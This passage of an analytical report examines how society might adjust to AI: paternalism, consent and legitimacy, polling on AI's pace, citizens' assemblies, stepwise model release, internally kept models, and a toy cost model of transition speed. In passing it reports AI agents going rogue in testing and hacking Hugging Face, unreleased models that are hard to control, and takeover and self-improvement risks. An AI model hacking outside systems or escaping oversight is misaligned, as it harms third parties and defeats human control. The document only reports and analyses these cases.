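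This research mostly concerns sudden physical danger, and Quarantelli deliberately leaves out financial panics. In a bank run, it makes sense for each depositor to withdraw money if the others are about to. An official warning that AI would destroy an industry might similarly start a rush to sell shares in its companies. Bad news can also depress people without making them panic. Officials may therefore reasonably delay a forecast by a few days to check it or to publish it when markets are closed.

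Delaying the forecast by many months would deprive people of time to prepare, which is one of the main things managed adjustment is supposed to give them. Bookkeepers could have used those months to save money or retrain, and students could have chosen a different course. If people learned of the delay, they would also have less reason to believe the next reassurance. Officials would do better to publish the forecast, explain how uncertain it is, and announce at the same time what help people can expect.

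### When a measure escapes or survives the objection

The objection does not apply to a measure that gives adults accurate information, or offers them help they can refuse without losing anything they have a right to. Nor does it apply if the people restricted have asked for the restriction, as with a lock on one's own account, or if the benefits to others are enough to justify the measure. Governments should have to provide evidence of those benefits because, as Mill warned, officials can represent almost any freedom as making some offence easier.

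A paternalistic measure can be justified if it prevents a serious enough harm, unless one thinks no benefit can outweigh the wrong of paternalism. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, accepts some mandates and bans that protect people from their own mistakes, such as compulsory seat belts. Restrictions are also easier to defend when they protect people's ability to choose later. Mill thought a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void, because the seller would give up all future freedom. If a particular AI companion left most of its users unable to stop using it, a limit on it could be justified in a similar way. An attachment that someone may later regret is much less serious.

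The measure should also work better than milder ones and be easy to reverse. Officials should be open about what they are doing and why. Dworkin considers the view that a nudge limits people's autonomy if they would reject its influence once they knew about it. Openness need not make a nudge less effective. In a study of choices about end-of-life care, a default had just as much effect when researchers disclosed that they had chosen it because defaults usually work.

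A compulsory three-day wait for AI companions doesn't meet these standards while warnings and voluntary locks remain untried. The case for making adults wait would be considerably stronger if a government had tried both, many users still came to serious harm, and a trial showed that waiting prevented much of that harm.

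## Who would manage it, and whether the public has agreed

A measure can be good for people, and free of paternalism, yet come from someone who has no right to impose it. The philosopher Bernard Williams once imagined an ideal organisation for rescuing people from suffering in other countries, an example Geoffrey Hawthorn recounts in his introduction to Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). Able and widely respected people would run it, billionaires would pay for it, and it would be strong enough to overcome any state that resisted. The remaining problem was "who would such a body answer to?"

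Anyone who manages the adjustment to AI faces the question of whether the public has agreed to it. A company answers mainly to its owners and a charity to its trustees. An elected government answers to its voters, but its decisions about AI may also affect people abroad who can't vote it out.

### Companies that cause the change and prepare people for it

Joshua Achiam, who has worked at OpenAI since 2017, first appeared as its "chief futurist" in February 2026, in a recording that OpenAI (2026) published. He describes his job as thinking through AI's effects on the world and being "an open and honest communicator" about what could go wrong as well as right. He thinks society should develop new safety nets or expand existing ones, and he considers access to AI, and knowing how to use it, a big part of resilience.

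OpenAI sells access to AI, so Achiam's advice to the public matches his employer's commercial interest. His interviewer also worked at OpenAI, on its Global Affairs team. Achiam may still be right about access, but an adviser with nothing to sell might have told some people to use AI less.

Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, wants the industry to change how it talks about AI. Angelo (2026) reports in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* that in April Lehane called some of the public conversation "not necessarily responsible". He had serious reason for concern, since a man had allegedly thrown a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home that month. He criticised both utopian and gloomy predictions. But he described the companies' job as explaining why AI is "going to be really good" for people, a claim that people disagree about.

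Other executives have made alarming forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Angelo suggests that such statements may help justify AI companies' high valuations. Companies can therefore benefit from both frightening and soothing forecasts, so the public can't correct for the bias by assuming it always runs in one direction.

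James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, objects to the assumption behind both kinds of forecast that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does. His December 2025 essay, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes a "manufacture of inevitability". In his account, when executives say superintelligence is inevitable, investors and researchers put their money and careers into it, governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies, and other approaches to AI go short of funds. These responses make the forecast more likely to come true. O'Sullivan wants people to ask who benefits from the belief.

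O'Sullivan treats superintelligence as largely speculative. That view is harder to defend after AI's progress in 2026, but his argument about power doesn't depend on it. AI may well become far more capable if companies keep building it, but that doesn't mean nobody can stop or slow them. Even some company leaders now favour ways to slow development. The possibility of stopping or slowing AI matters for managed adjustment because a programme that helps people adjust to something also encourages them to regard it as settled.

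AI companies could reply that they know the most. They can test systems before release and see which tasks people hand over to the released ones. A company that expected its products to displace bookkeepers and said nothing would deserve more criticism than companies get for speaking. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) accepts that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny".

This is a good reason to make companies disclose what they know, but a poor reason to let them decide how everyone else should prepare. Drug companies run trials of their own drugs, but regulators check the results and approve the label. Similarly, AI companies could publish figures on the tasks their systems are taking over, and leave official statisticians, unions and independent researchers to make forecasts from those figures.

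### Engineering consent

An organisation can try to produce public agreement instead of asking for it. Edward Bernays, an American pioneer of public relations, described how in *The Engineering of Consent* (1947). The campaigner works out what money, people and time are available, studies the subject, sets goals, and researches what the public believes and whom it listens to. He then chooses themes that appeal to people's motives, works through the leaders of groups such as unions and churches, and arranges events that will make news.

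Bernays called this "the very essence of the democratic process", since it relies on freedom to persuade rather than force. He wanted campaigners to educate people as well as win them over, but thought leaders often couldn't wait for the public to understand an issue. He admitted that people who don't deserve good will can win it and keep it "long enough to do a lot of damage".

Suppose a government wants AI tutors in every primary school. It learns that parents dislike screens but trust experienced teachers, so it promises "more time with the teacher" and invites reporters to watch a popular head teacher try the system. Everything it says might be true, but whether it is consulting parents or manipulating them depends largely on whether their objections can change the plan or only the way officials promote it.

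Bernays did allow that research might show a campaign needed different goals, and he thought a public relations adviser should correct the client's attitudes as well as the public's. On that view, managed adjustment could mean that an AI company adjusts to the public. In an earlier article, *Manipulating Public Opinion* (Bernays, 1928), he argued that a manipulator protects the public from himself by teaching it how to ask for what it wants. But this gives people little protection unless they can also refuse the manipulator's plans.

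### Getting used to less

People can also come to accept a situation without any campaign, because they stop hoping for something better. The philosopher Jon Elster explained adaptive preferences with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In the title chapter of his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, he asks why a society should judge its choices by how well they satisfy people's wants if people tend to want only what they can get. The fox would say he loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, but only because he has already given up on them.

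As Nussbaum explains in *Women and Human Development*, Elster used the term "adaptive preference" only for preferences that change without a person's control or awareness, and he put deliberate manipulation by someone else in a separate category. He also distinguished adaptation from learning. A learned preference usually lasts, whereas someone with an adaptive preference may like the country while living there and the city after moving to it.

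Martha Nussbaum thinks Elster is too suspicious of adaptation. Children stop wanting to fly like birds, for example, and she gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. She worries instead about people who stop wanting things they have a right to. In a desert area of southern India, she met severely malnourished women who had no reliable clean water and apparently had not been angry about it, because they knew no other way to live. A government programme made them much less content, and they began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

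Nussbaum also describes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine, 45.6% of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of widows did. Yet widows tended to have particularly poor health and nutrition. A government that relied on these answers would have concentrated on the wrong people.

AI could lead to both kinds of adaptation. A translator who gives up trying to outdo a machine may be adapting as Nussbaum did with her opera singing. But she may also stop expecting any say in how her employer uses AI, because nobody has ever listened to her. She would then be more like a woman Nussbaum calls Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay. Jayamma didn't protest because she thought nothing would change.

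Whether adaptation is a problem therefore depends partly on what people have a right to. Someone who believes in a right to meaningful work will worry about people who are content without it, while someone who sees work mainly as income may think they are being sensible. Contentment still matters, and Breakey says in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers would completely disregard adaptive preferences. Nussbaum agrees that what people want matters, and she cites the Indian women's satisfaction with the improvements, and their unwillingness to go back, as relevant to political choices.

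### When power produces its own acceptance

Williams proposed a test of the manager rather than of people's wants. In his view, a legitimate state must offer everyone under its power a justification for that power, beyond its ability to force them to obey. Under what he called the critical theory principle, people's acceptance of that justification doesn't count if the coercive power being justified produced it.

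In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, Aytac (2022) explains the principle as a rule against circular reasoning. If a state indoctrinates people and then cites their approval to justify its power, the reasoning is circular because the state used that power to produce the approval.

As Williams recognised, it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by". Every state educates its citizens, and many people first learn to value elections at a state school. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes one test, which is to ask whether people would still accept their rulers if they weren't subject to force. Another is to ask whether people have other reasons for what they accept. In a passage that Aytac quotes, Williams is concerned with people who discover that somebody's power is the *sole* reason they accept a moral claim. People who learned to value elections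 at school may since have seen a bad government voted out, which gives them a reason of their own.

Aytac objects that the principle still rules out too much. Some people approve of a state because its power over others is an important part of their identity. Their approval results from the state's power, but the state hasn't forced them to give it. For example, somebody might support a national AI programme out of pride in the country's strength.

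Williams was writing mainly about states, which have a power of arrest that AI companies lack. His principle is still a useful warning if people extend it to other kinds of power, as an earlier book of his may allow. If users came to believe that AI companies don't have too much influence only because of ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI couldn't fairly cite their opinion as evidence of consent. There is no good evidence that this has happened, but the possibility makes it important for people to have other sources of information about AI.

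### A contented population after ten years

A hypothetical country begins managing its adjustment to AI in 2027. The government pays everyone an income, an AI company supplies tutors to most schools, and a public campaign promotes the pleasures of a life with less work. By 2037, half of adults have no job. In a survey, 85% say they are content and 75% approve of the programme, and the government concludes that the public has agreed to it.

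The survey is good news. People usually adapt poorly to long-term unemployment, so the programme has probably helped. But the same answers could come from people who are living well, have stopped hoping for more, or have heard only one side. Researchers could look for evidence that distinguishes these groups.

| Question | Encouraging answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| How are people doing by other measures? | They are healthy, active and have friends | Their health is getting worse, though they say they are fine |
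| What do they do when an old option returns? | Most turn down a good job | Many apply for it |
| Do people with other sources of information agree? | Approval is similar where schools didn't use the AI tutors | Only people who had the tutors approve |
| What happens when they learn how the campaign worked? | Most still approve | Approval falls sharply |
| Could they have ended the programme? | Yes, after hearing from well-funded opponents | No, or only at a ruinous cost |

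These checks are imperfect. Someone who turns down a job in 2037 might have loved it in 2027, before her skills faded and her colleagues left. Schools that refused the tutors may serve families who already distrusted AI.

The last question matters most for legitimacy, and it can be answered without knowing what people privately think. If voters approved the programme at the start and could have ended it at later elections, the government doesn't have to rely on their contentment as evidence of consent. If they never had that choice, even sincere contentment would show only that the programme suited them, not that anyone had the right to impose it.

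### What Americans think about pace and trust

Americans have not given this kind of consent to the present pace of AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), an October poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right, and 8% too slowly. In a January Fox News poll, 59% said "too quickly", according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

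In August 2023, 72% of voters already preferred to slow AI development, according to a poll included in *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection by the advocacy group Public Citizen. CBS News found in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) that Americans want development slowed but not stopped.

Some of the largest majorities are harder to interpret. In *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries such as China. Someone could want more care without wanting AI to arrive later. People who say AI is moving too fast also may not accept the drawbacks of slowing it, such as waiting longer for a new medicine.

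Voters disagree about who should oversee AI. In the poll that Balara describes, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. Women and younger voters were more likely to choose the industry. Yet Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that only 20% of adults under 30 trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 30% a year earlier. Among all adults, the figure fell from 31% to 27%, which was still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

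Many people want the government to do more about AI but doubt that it will regulate AI well. In March 2026, 74% of adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 76% said businesses weren't transparent enough about using it. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said the government had done too little. Yet only 36% of voters in the January Fox News poll were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly. That was three points lower than in 2023, but the difference could be due to chance.

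Trust may also depend on who is in office. Democrats have become more sceptical than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. So a long programme of managed adjustment might lose much of the public's trust after an election, even if the programme stayed the same.

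If AI companies have been trying to engineer consent in the United States, they have had little success. Gallup found that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, while 9% thought it did more good than harm. Most of the rest thought it did equal amounts of both. People in other countries may feel differently, and an American majority can't consent on their behalf.

### Letting the public decide

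Toffler thought expert planners would fail if they worked alone. In the last chapter of *Future Shock*, he proposed "anticipatory democracy", in which ordinary people would help set long-term goals before new technology determined those goals. Countries, cities and neighbourhoods would hold "social future assemblies", with representatives of groups such as workers, churches and ethnic minorities. Besides making a moral case, he argued that as society changes faster and becomes more varied, planners need more feedback from the people their plans affect. For example, a court could hear from interpreters, defendants and lawyers before it replaced its interpreters with AI and they found other work.

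In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI proposed that the world's population should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults" of AI, though it didn't yet know how to arrange this. But it also described superintelligence as "inherently part of the technological path we are on", and argued that stopping it would require something like global surveillance. Under this proposal, the public would help decide how AI behaves, but not whether anyone should build superintelligence.

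OpenAI then gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic methods. Its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that public opinion often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, and that some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. But one team produced guidelines for AI, even on vaccines, that each had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Two teams found that taking part gave people more faith in the public's ability to guide AI.

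After the grants, OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team to bring public views into its models. In August 2025 the company reported that it had asked about 1,000 people in various countries how its models should behave, and had changed parts of the models' written rules that people disagreed with. Anthropic ran a similar exercise with about 1,000 Americans in 2023, and later added one of the resulting principles, on the rights of disabled people, to its rules for Claude.

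These were real changes, but the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. The public had no vote on when to release a model or how fast to improve it, nor did people who depended on GPT-4o have one on its withdrawal. In April 2026 Altman still wanted democratic processes to make "key decisions about AI" but didn't name any.

Citizens' assemblies are a more independent method. Organisers choose people by lot so that the group roughly resembles the population, then give them time to question experts, discuss the issue and make recommendations. O'Sullivan wants assemblies to have real authority over local uses of AI, such as facial recognition and predictive policing.

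Assemblies on AI have had mixed influence. In early 2024, 60 people in Belgium spent three weekends discussing AI and sent their recommendations to the government. But the European Union's negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of its AI law, so the panel came too late to change it much. In March 2024, about 450 people in Taiwan met online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, including ones that used AI to imitate celebrities. They wanted internet platforms to verify advertisers and share responsibility for people's losses, and parliament passed a law with similar requirements that July. The government already wanted to act against fraud, so the assembly may have strengthened the law rather than caused it.

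People chosen by lot don't answer to voters either. Ireland dealt with this problem by leaving the final decision to voters. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament examined the recommendations and put the ban to a referendum, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters chose to remove it.

A vote still leaves some people on the losing side. Williams argued that a political decision means only that the losers have lost, not that they were morally wrong or even mistaken. Treating them as opponents can show them more respect than treating them as people who haven't yet understood. Those who manage adjustment to AI could easily show less respect by treating anyone who objects to AI as someone who hasn't adjusted to it.

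A government could follow Ireland's example by asking a citizens' assembly whether courts may replace human interpreters with AI, then promising a parliamentary vote by a fixed date. Giving citizens a say over how fast AI improves would be much harder if the leading AI companies were in other countries.

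## Releasing AI in steps so that society can adjust

OpenAI releases successively stronger AI systems instead of working in private until it has something close to AGI. It calls this policy iterative deployment and argues that it gives people time to adjust. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman called the policy one of the company's best decisions and said it had become the industry standard.

### OpenAI's argument

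OpenAI argued in 2023 that people would learn more by using AI than by planning for it in the abstract, because most expert forecasts about AI had been wrong. Releasing everything at once would leave society with "one shot to get it right". If each system is instead only somewhat stronger than the last, users discover its faults while mistakes still do little harm, and legislators can write rules for something they have seen. A school can adjust more easily if its first encounter with AI is a chatbot that writes passable essays rather than a system that can do a pupil's entire coursework.

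Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* added that the company now expected AGI to develop through a long series of increasingly useful systems, rather than in the sudden leap it had once pictured. Developers would make each system safe by learning from the one before it. OpenAI attributed its decision to hold back GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to the older view.

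Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this history. The Decoder reports that he regards GPT-2's gradual release, which began with a smaller version, as an early case of iterative deployment. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes OpenAI's original statement that it "didn't release" GPT-2, which the company has since changed to "initially didn't release". The history matters because releasing a small version and waiting is more cautious than releasing each new model once it is ready. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage thinks the statement inclines OpenAI to release models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

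Safe Superintelligence, run by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, planned to go straight to superintelligence without selling anything on the way. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this would spare the company the "rat race" of the market. But he said he had come to put more weight on releasing AI incrementally, because even most people who work on AI can't imagine much stronger systems from a description and need to be shown them.

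### Small steps and long gaps

Releasing models one after another helps people adjust only under certain conditions. Each model has to be only a little stronger than the one before, or people still face a sudden change. The gaps between releases have to be long enough for people to notice problems and respond. What people learn from one model has to remain true of the next. The public also needs access to roughly what the companies have, because people can't get used to systems they haven't seen.

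When AI research is fast, releases cannot be both small steps and far apart. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept growing 180-fold every two years, as it did from March 2024, and each release matched the best model available at the time, the steps would be as follows.

| Time between releases | Growth in task length at each release |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 times |
| 6 months | 3.7 times |
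| 1 year | 13 times |
| 5 years | About 430,000 times |

The last row extrapolates far beyond the data, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A company would have to slow its research to have both small steps and long gaps.

### Whether the argument supports fast research

Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, made a similar objection. He argued that a company that really wanted society to adjust would wait to release each new system until society had fully adapted to the last one and alignment researchers had learned all they could from it. Instead, OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was about to announce GPT-4. Alexander granted that this was better than years of secret research followed by one huge release, but he thought there were many better plans between those extremes. He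 also thought that harmless chatbots did some damage by speeding up the field, which left less time before dangerous systems arrived.

He then guessed at OpenAI's reasons for hurrying. A careful company with a two-year lead might want to wait to use it until AI was nearly dangerous, because researchers would learn more from those systems than from weak ones. Faster progress now might also bring an early, frightening accident, and governments would have more time to respond if it happened five years before superintelligence rather than five months.

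Alexander doubted a lead would last. Rivals had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, and small startups soon matched its image generator. Alignment researchers told him that existing models already gave them as much work as they could handle. The plan also required companies to become more cautious just when their products became most valuable.

His point about leads has held up well, since several companies now compete at the frontier. The hope that an accident would make people more careful also has some support. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents went rogue during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the incident as adding urgency to the company's work on safeguards. But the agents were running unreleased models, so this warning didn't depend on releasing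 AI to the public.

### Mistakes that allow no second try

Another criticism appears in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in a series whose writers speak only for themselves. The essay distinguishes continuous progress, which follows past trends, from slow progress. OpenAI expects the world to change more after AGI than it has since the 1500s, and expects the transformation to start within a few years. Such a change would be abrupt even if it were forecast correctly. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of a separate AGI safety report, makes the same distinction. It assumes that steady increases in computing and research won't produce large jumps, but warns that accelerating progress could leave very little time to notice problems and react.

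The MIRI essay's more fundamental objection is that people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. If building superintelligence might kill everyone, uncertainty is a reason to wait, and the company should have to show that its system is safe before building it.

Patel defends learning from use with the examples of aeroplanes and the Linux operating system, which he thinks became more reliable mainly because people used them and engineers fixed what went wrong. Altman made a similar argument in August 2026, according to Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026). He said that nobody can solve safety by cutting off contact with reality, and that people who predicted the end of the world should update their forecasts because it hasn't happened. Neither argument fully answers the objection. A plane crash leaves most people unharmed and able to learn from it, which might not be true of an AI disaster.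 The safe use of weaker models is also limited evidence about much stronger ones. OpenAI itself said in its 2025 statement that lessons from earlier models were "useful but not definitive".

The objection is much stronger when stepwise release is meant to keep AI under control than when it is meant to help society adjust. A school that adopts a bad AI tutor can drop it, and a company that automates too much can hire people again. But failures of adjustment and failures of control can involve the same model. A system that helps pupils with their homework may also help criminals break into a hospital's computers, and the safeguards that separate these uses are imperfect.

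### Five to ten years for each advance

*Excessive AI growth-rate yields little socio-economic benefit* (Nardo, 2023) argues that an economy can adapt to new technology only up to some maximum rate, and that faster progress adds risks without adding benefits. Prices, contracts and investments take years to change. Students spend three to six years at university, employees change jobs every five to ten years, and large government projects take two to ten. From these figures, Nardo concluded that society would need five to ten years to absorb ChatGPT, so releasing GPT-4 between 2028 and 2033 would have brought the same benefits.

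The list shows that many parts of society change slowly, but it doesn't show that they have to finish adjusting to one model before starting on the next. Readers who commented on the essay made this objection. A company that adopts AI in 2024 can begin with the latest model, just as countries without landlines went straight to mobile phones. Some users would also benefit from a better model within weeks, and a country that waited ten years might fall behind one that didn't.

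These objections apply better to people who buy AI than to people who compete with it. A company can switch AI subscriptions in a month. A student who began a four-year translation degree in 2022 chose it before ChatGPT existed and graduated several generations of AI later. Longer gaps between models would have given her more time to reconsider, but her future employer could safely have skipped most of those models. So Nardo's five to ten years is a reasonable rough guide to how long a career choice lasts, but a poor estimate of how long everyone must wait before a better model is useful.

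### Whether holding back stores up a larger jump

Supporters of quick release argue that holding systems back only makes the eventual change more sudden. If a company continues its research but releases nothing for a year, the public gets a year's progress at once. At the rate in the table, that means one 13-fold step instead of four steps of about 1.9-fold each. A rival might also release a similar system first, and then the company's restraint would have delayed the jump without making it smaller. This is a sound argument against secrecy, but it assumes that research continues at full speed.

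A second version of the argument covers research too. During a pause in AI research, chips could keep improving and companies could keep building data centres. When the pause ended, those companies could use the extra computing power to train a much stronger model than the last one. Alexander described a related possibility, in which slow research leaves easy improvements undiscovered. An AI slightly more capable than people might then find them and improve itself very quickly. If researchers find these improvements now, later progress will depend more on buying computers, which is slow and hard to hide. On this view, going faster today makes the transition slower later, when extra time is more useful because people can study systems that are nearly dangerous.

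Even if progress speeds up after a pause, the pause can still give society more time overall. Suppose a six-month pause lets enough computing power build up to cut three months from the later path to dangerous AI. Society still gains three months. The pause is a bad trade only if a month near the end is worth more than twice as much as a month now. That might be true for alignment researchers, but courts and schools still have a lot of adjusting to do to existing AI, so they can make good use of a month now.

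Fast releases can also build up the potential for rapid progress later. Popular products bring in revenue and investment, which companies spend on more computing power for the next model. Whether hurrying now would make the final stage slower depends on how much of the extra money goes into larger data centres, and on whether anyone limits their growth.

### The record since ChatGPT

Sam Altman expected GPT-4 to upend the software business soon after its release in 2023, but it didn't. In The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, he explains that "the economy just has so much inertia" and says he is grateful for this because it makes the transition slower and smoother. He still pastes text between messaging apps himself, although he has an AI tool that could do it for him.

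A rapid series of releases hasn't caused the sudden economic collapse that some people feared, but that is at least partly because people have been slow to change their habits, rather than because of OpenAI's release schedule. Slow adoption also weakens the case for learning through use, because people who have barely changed how they work haven't learned much about what stronger AI will do to their jobs.

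Altman has also worried about the speed. In Windows Central's *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman admits AI might be moving too fast*, he says that no other technology has spread so quickly and that people need time to adapt and give their input, adding, "You could imagine us getting that wrong." Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* reports that he said the world is "not prepared" for the coming models.

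Schools are a fair test of whether the gaps between releases have been long enough. Teachers became aware of the problem of AI-written homework almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, which fits OpenAI's argument. Yet nearly four years later, New York and Los Angeles were still restricting AI in schools, with little good evidence to guide them. Releasing a model gives people experience with it, but someone still has to compare the results to find out what works.

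Some lessons have carried over from one model to the next. After the protests over GPT-4o, for example, OpenAI gave longer notice before withdrawing some of its other models. Claude Mythos Preview, however, was much stronger at cybersecurity than Anthropic's previous leading model, which was only two months old. Anthropic decided not to make the new model generally available because of its "large increase in capabilities", and gave it to a limited set of partners to use for defence. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes how the partners were to strengthen existing software before others had such a tool.

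Releasing AI in steps gives some people access before others. Software maintainers, who had urgent work to do, received Anthropic's Mythos model before the general public. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial summary, Anthropic's staff had an early version on 24 February 2026. The company released a later version, Mythos 5, to the public on 9 June, about three and a half months afterwards, according to the unofficial site mythos.one.

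A company can't preserve such a head start for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models anyone can download trail the leading closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. That is enough time to fix a lot of software but not to redesign a degree course.

### Models that only the companies use

Stepwise release also assumes that the public sees roughly what the companies have, and by late 2026 this was no longer true. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal model stronger than Mythos 5, as Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reported. That month, an unreleased version of Claude made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) predicted that the techniques used would not lead to a proof of the hypothesis.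 By late November, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased Claude to prove the hypothesis.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some want to keep future frontier models internal, while others want to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, but the mathematical results make the capability gap hard to dispute.

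The companies haven't announced that they will stop releasing their strongest models, but OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman expected OpenAI to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". Slower releases would give people more time to adjust, but the timing of each release still wouldn't depend on whether they had adjusted to the last one.

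Other researchers expected more secrecy. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public release. Such models could speed up their owner's research, and competitors can learn to imitate a model they can access. A company could also sell weaker versions and keep the full model internal. But companies also want to earn money from their best work and show it off.

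If companies kept their strongest models internal, people could not adjust to those models by using them, but would still feel their effects. For example, a company might sell translations made by a model that no translator had tried. Similarly, OpenAI suggested in 2025 that it might release technologies developed by a risky AI instead of the AI itself. Outsiders could use those technologies, but would find it harder to judge what was coming next. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that companies use internal models to develop later ones, so decisions that outsiders cannot examine affect what the public eventually gets and when.

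Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* also points out that a fixed delay before release hides more progress from the public as research speeds up. At the rate in the table, a public model six months behind the internal one would manage tasks about a quarter as long. If progress became twice as fast, the same delay would reduce that to about one-thirteenth.

Secrecy doesn't remove the danger either. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic told Mills, and the Hugging Face hack supports this.

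### What stepwise release can do for adjustment

Stepwise release works best for problems that users can notice and fix themselves. It lets a teacher discover that take-home essays no longer test much, or a company discover which work still needs a person. It helps much less when people make decisions that outlast the current model, or lose work because others use AI. A translator who has tried every version of ChatGPT may understand her position better, but that does not replace lost income.

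Companies could make the policy more useful by releasing models first to the people who have the most preparation to do, as Anthropic did with software maintainers. They could also say what they want to learn from each release and publish the findings before the next one. OpenAI doesn't explain in either of its two statements how to tell whether society has adjusted.

When a company keeps a model internal, disclosing information about it can partly substitute for releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on internal models, and proposes that developers disclose their capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Written reports wouldn't fully solve the problem Sutskever raised, that people struggle to imagine stronger AI. Companies could also give judges, teachers and union officials supervised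 demonstrations of these models. A judge who had watched an unreleased model fake a witness's voice would have a better idea of which rules of evidence to change than one who had only read that it could.

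## Slowing AI progress to gain time

In 2026, leaders of the biggest AI companies began asking for limits on how fast AI improves. They mainly want time to make AI safe. A slower pace might also give bookkeepers, schools and courts longer to adjust. But sick people would wait longer for new treatments, and a company or country that slowed down alone might just fall behind.

### How long the change should take

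The following model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are assumptions. It assumes a society can choose the speed of a beneficial change, as Polanyi's account of enclosure does. It also includes the losses from delay, which the earlier model of lagging institutions left out.

Suppose AI will change how people live and work by an amount *D*, spread evenly over *T* years. Each year then brings *D*/*T* of change and *c*(*D*/*T*)² of harm, where *c* measures how badly people cope with disruption. Doubling the change in a year quadruples the harm, for example because more displaced workers compete for the same vacancies. Over *T* years, the total harm is *cD*²/*T*.

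The completed change is worth *B* a year. During the change, people get half of that on average, so they miss benefits worth *BT*/2. The total loss is *cD*²/*T* + *BT*/2, which is lowest when *T* = *D*√(2*c*/*B*). With *D* = 1, *c* = 50 and *B* = 4, the best length is five years.

| Length of the change (years) | Disruption | Delayed benefits | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| 2.5 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
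| 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 40 | 42.5 |

A government that aimed for five years and got four or six would lose almost nothing. Taking half or twice the ideal time increases the harm by only a quarter. Large mistakes are much worse, particularly when they leave too little time.

Arguments about how well people cope are arguments about *c*. Toffler would have set it high, while anyone impressed by how well most people recover from divorce or a layoff would set it lower. Social measures can also change it. If good unemployment insurance and job advice halved *c*, the best length for the change would fall to about three and a half years and the total cost to about 14. A country that helps displaced workers well can therefore handle faster AI progress. Arguments about how soon AI will cure diseases or make people richer are about *B*. Because of the square root, someone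 who thinks the benefits are four times as valuable should want the change to take half as long.

The model leaves out the danger that AI causes a catastrophe, which is the main reason people want to slow it down. It also leaves out rivals who might refuse to slow down. It adds together harms to different people, such as a bookkeeper who loses her job and a patient who dies waiting for a drug. It assumes that slower research means slower change in people's lives, which is plausible for programmers, who adopt new AI models quickly, but less so for most firms, which have barely used the AI they already have.

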